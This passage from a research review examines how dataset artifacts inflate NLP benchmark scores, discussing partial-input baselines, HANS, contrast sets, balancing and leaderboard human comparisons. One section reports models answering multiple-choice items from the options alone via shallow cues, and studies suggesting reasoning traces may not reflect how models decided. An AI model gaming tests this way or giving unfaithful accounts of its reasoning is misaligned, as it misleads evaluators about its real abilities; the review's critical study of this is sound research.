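| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
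| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had chosen the right option but could not produce the right answer by itself.

No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so two of the researchers marked about 800 responses for each benchmark. Recent models doing answer matching agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Models that judged responses without the reference answer agreed less with the humans, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least.

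Agreement for multiple choice is low partly because the researchers took the correctness of the free answer as the truth, and recognising a right answer is a different skill from producing one. The human markers, like the matching models, compared responses with the reference answer. The agreement between them shows that models can do this comparison well, but if a reference answer is wrong, both would mark a correct response as wrong.

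Rankings also changed on the questions that could be answered without options. Models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models, including a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, moved down. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored about 60%.

Answer matching needs a second model, but it cost no more than multiple choice across the 17 models tested, and less with some matching models. Models write longer responses when they can see options. They usually solve the problem first, and if their result isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one. On the item whose right answer is "0", Google's Gemma 3 calculated about 2.9 J/K both with and without the options. When it had options, it then chose the nearest one, 3.2.

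The main drawback of answer matching is that many existing questions don't work without their options, because they are too vague or have several good answers. Of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, 126 were suitable. For MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter first cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the researchers then judged 493 of a sample of 800 to be suitable, which suggests that roughly three in ten of the original questions would pass both steps. Law, psychology and history lost the most. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could be marked correct for giving a vague answer or listing several, so they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check on models that do well only under answer matching.

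## What a partial-input score proves

A partial-input baseline score close to chance does not prove that a dataset has no artifacts, and a high score does not prove that models trained on the dataset ignore the rest of each item, though people often draw these conclusions.

### A low score does not clear a dataset

*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) is a recent example of the first conclusion. It reports that two models did much worse with only the hypothesis than with both sentences, and infers that the dataset "does not exhibit hypothesis-only artifacts". But this drop shows only that the models gained something from the premise. BERT's accuracy on SNLI also falls by 18 points without the premise, from 88.3% to 70.1%, even though SNLI's hypotheses are full of cues to the label. Testing for artifacts requires comparing the hypothesis-only score with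 the majority baseline.

Even a score at chance would show only that the hypotheses alone don't reveal the labels. Feng and colleagues showed this by building two deliberately flawed datasets from SNLI. For the first, they copied every item three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that gets the whole item can take the answer directly from the premise.

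A premise-only baseline would catch that trick. For the second dataset, they therefore split the answer between the two sentences, adding one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
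| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so either code word alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it. In an extreme version, the items contain only the code words. Both partial-input baselines can then do no better than chance, while a model that sees both words can answer every item correctly without understanding a sentence.

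A perfect inference dataset would produce the same baseline scores, because its labels would also depend on the two sentences together. Partial-input baselines can't distinguish a relation in meaning from a trivial pattern that needs both parts. One such pattern occurs naturally in SQuAD, where questions borrow words from the passage.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. BERT's accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6% when they added one word, the last noun of the premise. The hypothesis-only model failed on 29.9% of the items, which researchers call "hard", so the gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the hard items.

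In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, while the model with the extra word correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training items included several in which a child smiles at a camera and the hypothesis says a child is crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to people, but that is debatable, since children in photos often smile at the camera. In their other example, the extra word is "train" and the hypothesis says a boy is playing with toys, which is even closer to legitimate evidence. So some of the 15% probably reflects sensible guesses from a fragment of the premise. The experiment still shows that passing a model's "hard" subset doesn't require reading the premise properly.

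Researchers can test for any shortcut they have thought of, but they can't list every shortcut in advance. Feng and colleagues remark that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

### Changing the context while keeping the cue

A high partial-input score doesn't prove that models ignore the rest of the input. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022), RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 91% with premises, so the full model must have used the premises for some items. It might still have relied on cues in the hypothesis for items that can be answered from the hypothesis alone.

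Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by editing the premise so that the correct label changed, without changing the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted its original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

They chose items that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases had labelled correctly, because those were the likeliest to contain cues. One of them edited 50 items for each possible change of label, and the other checked the new labels without seeing the intended ones. The table shows how often the full RoBERTa model, with no further training, gave the new label:

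| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that always followed the hypothesis cue would have kept the old label and got most of these items wrong. The simple classifier did roughly that and scored 16%, partly because the researchers had used its correct answers to choose the items. RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it usually followed the premise instead of the cue.

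RoBERTa was least successful, at 42%, when a neutral item became an entailment. It may have kept predicting neutral for hypotheses with added details, even when the new premise confirmed those details. With 50 items, the margin of error is about 14 points, but 42% is still far below the other five figures.

Srikanth and Rudinger repeated the experiment with 300 items from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, for instance, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. Workers had written these extra sentences on request, and a model given only those sentences scored 65%. When the researchers changed the rest of the item so that the right answer flipped, RoBERTa changed its answer to match about 75% of the time.

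Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but not proof that they are. Their results support this, though RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited SNLI items was 18 points below its ordinary score. Awkward edits or unclear labels may explain some of the drop, but some of it is probably due to the model relying on cues in the partial input.

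The warning was justified in other cases, such as the argument task. BERT did nearly as well there with the warrants alone as with the full input, and it fell to chance when Niven and Kao reversed the claims. Editing the context distinguishes this case from SNLI, which the partial-input score alone cannot do.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automate a cruder version of the test. They replace one part of an item with the same part of another item, repeat this five times, and check whether the model changes its answer. With a random new premise, the right label is normally "neutral", so a model that still answers "contradiction" is probably relying on the hypothesis. The method needs no human editing, but it can't test items that the model had already labelled neutral.

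*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa without useful context by giving it uninformative premises. Its answers matched the original labels 23.3 points more often for hypotheses with known cues than for "hard" ones, and on the hard ones it did worse than chance. This is compatible with Srikanth and Rudinger's result, because a model can have a strong default answer based on the hypothesis and still drop it when the premise supports a different one.

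### Choosing an answer without the question

For multiple-choice tests, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built similar pairs without writing anything new. They searched six commonsense datasets for two questions in which the right answer to each matched a wrong option of the other. They then gave both questions only those two right answers as options, so a model that picks the same option both times gets just one question right.

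The search produced 820 questions. Twelve language models ranked in almost the same order on these as on the original 7,611, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of examples in the prompt. This measure compares the order of every pair of models. Of the 66 pairs, four changed order at a τ of 0.88 and three at 0.91. So no model ranked where it did because it was unusually good at exploiting the options. But the order would also have stayed the same if all twelve had exploited the options about equally, so the result is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the scores.

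Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), twelve models answered 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All twelve scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would score about 25%.

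Reasoning raised accuracy in about 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little to its choices-only score. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. Their scores with the question may therefore come mostly from the options, perhaps because the questions were too hard for them to answer that way. When they reasoned first, having the question made a clear difference.

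Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the reasoning traces that three models wrote for ARC without the question, half of them leading to right answers and half to wrong ones. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | The option "need energy to survive" is true of all living things |
| Ruling out false options | Rabbits eat plants, not mice |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
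| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

They regard only the last as a way of avoiding what the test is meant to measure. The other four use knowledge or reasoning, much as a student does when making an informed guess from partial knowledge. In the ARC traces, shallow cues were more common when the model was wrong.

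The classification is generous in places. If three options are non-renewable resources, the fourth stands out, and guides to writing exam questions treat an odd one out as a fault. Balepur and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. They count this as a shallow shortcut, although it also involves noticing a pattern.

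When a model that had to guess the question chose the right option, its guess meant the same as the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Llama 2's guesses had matched less often in the 2024 choices-only study.

This looks like good evidence that the models succeed by working out the question, but a model might instead choose an option because of its style and then write a question to fit it. If it chose the right option, its question would have a fair chance of matching the original, whereas a question written for a wrong option could hardly match. The low match rate for failures is therefore almost guaranteed however the model chose. The high match rate for successes is more informative, because a right option can answer many questions, and finding the original one so often takes some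 skill or memory. None of the guesses repeated a question word for word, but Balepur and colleagues say that they can't rule out leaked test items.

The wording of the instructions matters here too, as it did when researchers told models to guess about missing images. Balepur and colleagues told the models to "use any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, some models scored slightly lower, mainly because they declined to answer more often.

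### How far to trust the written reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers who use traces as evidence to test first whether the traces reflect how the model decided. Balepur and colleagues ran three such tests:

- Models usually kept the answer they had given without reasoning, so the reasoning didn't replace their behaviour with something new.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
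- In 42 questions, the researchers altered the options, for example by duplicating the right answer or making it nonsensical. The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

The traces passed all three tests, and the researchers treat them as "soft evidence". But a justification written after the decision could also pass the first two. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes an answer that depends on the trace from one that comes directly from the prompt while the trace merely agrees with it. Telling them apart requires changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, which none of the three tests did. The third test shows that models mention some features of the options, but a duplicated answer is far easier to notice than a slight difference in length or hedging.

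Other research gives reasons for caution. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which they kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics with traces taken from unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, although they never wrote a valid trace. They may have done useful reasoning internally that the text didn't record.

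The traces therefore show that models can produce sensible reasoning from the options to the answer, so a high choices-only score doesn't prove that the options contain stylistic cues. The traces can't show how much of the score came from such reasoning. Changing an option and checking whether the answer changes, as in the kitchen example, gives better evidence, but Balepur and colleagues present only that one case.

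### Should any single word predict the label?

All of this assumes that one can recognise an artifact on finding it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader has to look at the context. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word *w* and each of its *k* labels *y*,

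$$p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{k}$$

Any departure from this counts as spurious, whether the word is "sleeping" or "amazing".

They test for a departure with a *z*-statistic. If *n* items contain the word, a share *p̂* of them have the label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1/*k* is the share expected under the rule, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other items in SNLI's training set. Here *n* is 2,381, *p̂* is 0.995 and *p*<sub>0</sub> is 1/3. The denominator is 0.0097, so *z* is about 68. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. With that many tests, *z* has to exceed about 5 to keep the risk of any false alarm at 1%.

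The statistic *z* grows with the size of the dataset even if people's habits stay the same. Gardner and colleagues model those habits as rejection, in which a writer who would otherwise produce balanced items discards some of those that pair a certain word with a certain label. Suppose the two labels are positive and negative, and writers discard one in ten of the negative items containing some word. Then 52.6% of the remaining items with that word are positive. With 1,000 such items, *z* is 1.7, which could easily be chance, but with 100,000 it is 16.6. Large datasets will therefore nearly always fail the test.

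A word with a high *z* may also be little help in guessing the label. In this example, it raises accuracy from 50% to 52.6%. PMI measures how strongly a word is associated with a label, while *z* measures how sure one can be that there is any association.

To see whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI an empty premise and a one-word hypothesis. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. The high-*z* words raised the model's average probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. So the model had learned the associations, but one-word sentences are so unnatural that the test is weak evidence of how it treats those words in context.

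### What would be left after balancing everything

If every association between a word and a label is a fault, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until none remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't work, using a training set of four reviews:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
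| not bad | Positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. But a model can still memorise the four pairs of words, and may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, and then nothing in these reviews would indicate the sentiment. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words leaves nothing to learn.

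Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI's training items to spread thousands of single words more evenly across the labels. The average imbalance for single words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but for a sample of two-word phrases it rose from 0.059 to 0.122. RoBERTa trained on the reweighted data still did significantly better on items whose words pointed to the right label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think complete balance would be undesirable. Most of what a text conveys goes unsaid, so readers need defaults. People asked who the US president is will name the current one unless the context suggests another year or a television series. A model trained on data in which every such association cancels out would have no defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models learn when context overrides a default, and ask for more information or decline to answer when neither helps. To illustrate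 how current models answer anyway, they gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence about a film that "turned out different than what I thought". The classifier labeled the sentence "positive" with 99.99% confidence, apparently because it began "To my great surprise".

Their argument shows that balancing can't remove every unwanted association while keeping everything worth learning. Removing the worst ones may still be useful, and they say that partial balancing can help models generalise. The point about defaults applies mainly to training data. Models don't need to learn anything from a test set, so its designers can balance the hypotheses across labels as long as the premise and hypothesis together still determine the answer.

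### Informative words and spurious ones

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the rule itself. A word is informative if it helps predict the label. By another common definition of "spurious", a word is spurious if replacing it with a different word would not change the true label. He uses simple restaurant reviews to show that a word can have either property without the other.

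Suppose 40% of reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. The word "pizza" is then a good clue to sentiment, since four out of five pizza reviews are positive. But changing "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. "Pizza" is informative but spurious, and a model that relies on it will fail wherever people prefer sushi.

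Suppose that half of the positive reviews contain "was delicious" and half contain "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts sentiment by itself, so both satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule. Yet changing either one reverses the meaning of the review. If writers use negation less than half the time, "delicious" predicts positive sentiment, and under the rule it counts as spurious, just like "pizza". Eisenstein points out that real language almost never has the exact balance the rule requires.

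These toy sentences are enough to show that the two properties differ. Counting words or training a partial-input baseline can reveal which cues predict the label, but deciding which of those cues are a problem takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that neither definition suits words that the label really depends on. In inference, for example, deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the right label, so a model can't treat the word as irrelevant, but the model shouldn't answer "contradiction" just because the word is there.

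## How artifacts change the meaning of leaderboard scores

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark. Artifacts inflated these scores, though usually by less than the most quoted figures suggest. They sometimes changed the rankings, but often didn't. Progress was mostly real, but leaderboards were a poor measure of how much there had been. When people learn that a benchmark contains artifacts, they tend to conclude that its scores are too high, that its ranking is wrong, or that several years of progress were an illusion, but each of these claims needs different evidence.

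### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets into Easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard items, which it had not. They then retrained three leading inference models of the time, which all used both sentences, and scored them on each part. The last column shows these scores reweighted to estimate what each model would get if the hypotheses alone contained no clues to the labels.

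| Test set | Model | Full | Easy | Hard | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 77.1% |
| | ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 78.4% |
| | DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| MultiNLI, matched | DAM | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| | ESIM | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| | DIIN | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The 72.7% understates what the best SNLI model can do without artifacts, because the Hard set consists of the items on which the cues point to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of "no", a strong sign of contradiction. Once the contradictions containing "no" are moved to the Easy set, most of the remaining hypotheses with that word are neutral or entailed. A model that always followed the classifier's cues would score 0% on the Hard set, but it would get a third of the items right if the cues were uninformative.

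A benchmark's hard set can contain a stronger cue than its normal set. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that guesses the label from the hypothesis's length has an F1 score of 39.0% on the normal set but 54.0% on the hard set, partly because the hard set contains a larger share of entailments.

The reweighting corrects for this selection. If the cues carried no information, they would point to the right label a third of the time, so a third of the items would be Easy and two thirds Hard. For DIIN on SNLI, that gives

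$$\frac{93.4 + 2 \times 72.7}{3} = 79.6$$

By this estimate, artifacts raised DIIN's score by about seven points on SNLI and five on MultiNLI. The estimate assumes that Easy and Hard items are otherwise equally difficult, which is doubtful. For instance, mislabeled items probably end up in the Hard set more often, which would make the estimate too high. But the classifier also missed cues that a stronger one would have found, which would make the estimate too low.

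The gap is much smaller for current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MultiNLI in a similar way, and OLMo 3 32B, an open model they did not train on the task, scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones. On their newly written items, all eight language models scored at least 98% when the items followed MultiNLI's style and 93–98% when they lacked the best-known giveaways, a drop of one to five points for each model.

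### HANS and the rules that MultiNLI rewards

Models can also exploit word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test whether models used three rules of thumb. Under each rule, the premise entails a certain kind of hypothesis. The counts are of MultiNLI training pairs, and each row includes the pairs in the rows below it.

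| Rule: the premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

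McCoy and colleagues built HANS by generating 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The three rules give the right answer for half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI recognised nearly all the entailed pairs. On the non-entailed half, where chance is 50%, they scored below 10% in most cases. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they weren't following the three rules.

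These results are weak evidence about whether BERT's 84% on MultiNLI was inflated. Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs contradict the lexical overlap rule. If the test set has a similar share, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. The score fairly measured BERT's performance on pairs like MultiNLI's, but readers were wrong to treat it as a measure of inference in general.

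BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training, according to *UNMASK* (2026). *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found large differences among language models not trained specifically for the task. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
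| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4, a 2023 model, averaged about 90% on HANS when the entailed pairs were included. But Feng, An and colleagues (2025) report only 65.1% in *C2PO*, perhaps because they used a different prompt or version. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 99.6%, but they built part of its training data from HANS.

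McCoy and colleagues had already shown that such training works. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training set, most of their models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score stayed about the same. But the improvement did not always transfer. When they left entailed passive sentences out of the added pairs but kept non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the entailed ones, probably because it had learned to reject passives.

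Fine-tuning on a little MultiNLI data can leave newer models with the same weakness. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model trained this way got 39% and 45% of the non-entailed pairs right. The near-zero scores of 2019 therefore don't apply to language models in general, but a model tuned on a benchmark can still learn its shortcuts. The high scores Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report on new items don't show how the strongest current models would do on HANS, since those items weren't designed to test word overlap.

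### Contrast sets

HANS uses artificial sentences about a few known rules. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test that stays closer to the original benchmark. Experts, preferably the people who built it, make small edits to test items that usually change the right answer. If a sentence about two photos correctly says that two chow dogs are face to face in one of them, an expert might change "two" to "three". The rest of the wording stays the same, including any artifacts in it, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

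The experts made these edits without consulting a model, to avoid targeting one model's mistakes. For many datasets, they produced 1,000 items in about a person-week. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the best of its time on each. *Consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. The table covers seven of the datasets. DROP and Quoref use F1 scores, and people took the tests for only four of the ten datasets.

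| Dataset | Model: original | Model: edited | Consistency | People: original | People: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | – | – |
| DROP (calculations from a text) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% | – | – |
| NLVR2 (sentences about two photos) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% | – | – |
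| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| ROPES (applying a text to a situation) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 76.0% | 73.0% |

People's scores fell far less than the models' did, so extra difficulty can't explain most of the drop, though it may explain a good part on Quoref. The edited score is biased downward, as the Hard score is, because a cue that favoured the old answer now favours a wrong one. The average of the original and edited scores is a fairer estimate when each original example has one edited version. For IMDb this average is 89.0%, about five points below the original score.

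Consistency is harder to interpret than it looks, because it depends on accuracy and on the size of the sets. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out what to expect. Suppose a test has *n* pairs and a model gets *a* of the 2*n* items right. If its right answers fall at random, the probability that it gets exactly *c* pairs completely right is

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

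The numerator counts the ways to choose the *c* complete pairs, then the pairs with one right answer, and then which item in each of those pairs is right. The denominator counts the ways to get *a* items right. With five pairs and eight right answers, a model completes three pairs in 40 of the 45 possible cases and four pairs in the other 5. In a large test, the expected consistency is close to the square of the accuracy.

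RoBERTa's consistency on ROPES was 17.6%, and a program that analyses sentence structure had nearly the same on its own contrast set, 17.3%. RoBERTa averaged 40.1% over the original and edited items, so its expected consistency was about 16% if its errors were scattered at random. The program averaged 55.3%, so its expected consistency was about 31%. It fell far below that because it rarely changed its analysis when an edit required it. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program seems to have favoured one reading of "demanded talks with" whatever followed.

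All these scores come from models of 2020 or earlier, and later models did better. Johnson and Marasović list 2021 results for T5 on a version of ROPES with paired questions. T5's consistency was 52.1% after ordinary training and 64.7% after training on related questions together.

A contrast set can reveal failures but can't rule them out, since nobody can write every possible edit of an item. A weak set may not reveal failures either. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that models often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test, possibly because the edited items were too easy.

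### Why inflated scores can still rank models correctly

Suppose one model can work out 80% of the answers in an inference test and another 70%, and both follow a cue on the remaining items. If the cue is right two thirds of the time, they score 93.3% and 90.0%. If the cue were right only one third of the time, the rate expected by chance, they would score 86.7% and 80.0%. The cue inflates both scores and halves the gap, but the better model stays ahead.

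On both SNLI and MultiNLI, DIIN beat ESIM and ESIM beat DAM, on the full test set and on the Hard subset. DIIN led DAM by 1.8 points on the full SNLI test set and 3.3 on its Hard subset, and by 5.0 and 8.3 points on MultiNLI. Artifacts therefore mainly made it harder to tell these models apart.

The ranking changes if models differ enough in how well they exploit the cue. If the stronger model in the example guessed at random instead of following the cue, it would score 86.7% and rank below the weaker one.

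Balepur and Rudinger had reason to suspect that the ability to answer from the options alone affected rankings on multiple-choice tests, since the models that ranked highest also tended to do best when shown only the options. But on their 820-question contrast set, where that ability doesn't help, the twelve models kept almost the same order. One explanation is that answering from the options also takes knowledge, so the models that gained most from doing so were already the best. The contrast set has only two options per question and comes from six commonsense datasets, so the result may not hold for other kinds of test.

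Rankings did change elsewhere. When the Story Cloze Test's endings were collected again, the Illinois system that had held the record fell behind a classifier that ignored the stories. Of the four models McCoy and colleagues tested, SPINN scored lowest on MultiNLI (67.0%) but highest on HANS's non-entailed subsequence pairs. Removing questions that models could answer without the image swapped second and third place on two medical and college-level benchmarks, though the swaps were small enough to be chance. Dropping the answer options moved some models up and others down, but it also changed the skill being tested. An artifact is most likely to distort a ranking when the ranked systems are built or trained very differently.

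### Comparisons with people

Many leaderboards include a human score, which has shaped how people describe progress. When *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a collection of language tasks, models based on BERT trailed people by nearly 20 points. By early 2021, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Microsoft's DeBERTa averaged 90.3, just ahead of the human baseline of 89.8.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked at how researchers had obtained such human scores:

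- People usually answered only a sample of the test. On BoolQ they answered 100 questions, 3% of the total, and scored 89.0%. The margin of error is about six points, and the best model was 3.4 points ahead.
- On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote, but on one it was an average of individuals. On the first version of SQuAD, it came from comparing one person's answer with other people's, which probably made it too low.
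- Pay varied from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody reported it.
- Some gold answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the gold answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

Artifacts make the comparison even less fair. The leading systems had trained on items with the same regularities as the test, while workers typically saw 20 or 30 practice items. Declerck and colleagues point out that systems can find correlations between training and test items that people can't. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also note that on ambiguous items a trained model can learn which label annotators usually choose, while a person reports their own judgement. Neither group measured how much these advantages affected scores, so it isn't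 known how many of the "superhuman" systems would still outscore people in a fair comparison.

Models have still made real progress, including large improvements on the tests that revealed older models' weaknesses. The best score on hard MultiNLI items in 2018 was 64.1%, and OLMo 3 32B got 87.4% on a similar set. GPT-4 did far better than BERT on HANS. But leaderboard scores overstated what earlier models could do, suggesting human-level understanding several years too early.

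### What a useful benchmark needs

Bowman and Dahl argued in 2021 that no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met all four of these criteria:

- A good score should imply that the system can do the task reliably on the kind of text the benchmark covers.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them.

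Under Bowman and Dahl's first criterion, a benchmark can contain artifacts, but too few for a system to get near human scores without the skills being tested. The chest X-ray benchmark clearly fails this criterion because a text-only model beat radiology residents on it, but a hypothesis-only score of 70% on SNLI isn't enough by itself to make SNLI fail.

When artifacts inflate scores, models have less room to improve, and detecting the smaller differences between them takes far more test items. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A benchmark can also reward bias. For example, a model may gain points on SNLI by learning the stereotypes in its hypotheses.

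### How to read a new score

A reader who wants to know what a new score means can go through these steps:

1. Find the majority baseline and the partial-input score. The partial-input model should be about as strong as the one being scored, and if the latter trained on the benchmark, it should have too.
2. Work out the two gaps. On SNLI, the majority baseline is 34%, and RoBERTa scored 70% without premises and 91% with them. The premises therefore added about 21 points, and up to 36 points could have come from the hypotheses alone.
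3. Compare the model's scores on the items that the baseline got right and wrong. Reweight them as in the SNLI example instead of treating the lower one as the model's true ability.
4. Look for results on items where the context changes and the cue stays the same. If the items come in pairs, compare consistency with the square of the accuracy.
5. Before trusting a ranking, check that the order holds on those items and that the gaps are larger than chance would produce.
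6. Before comparing models with people, check that both answered the same items and how much practice each had.

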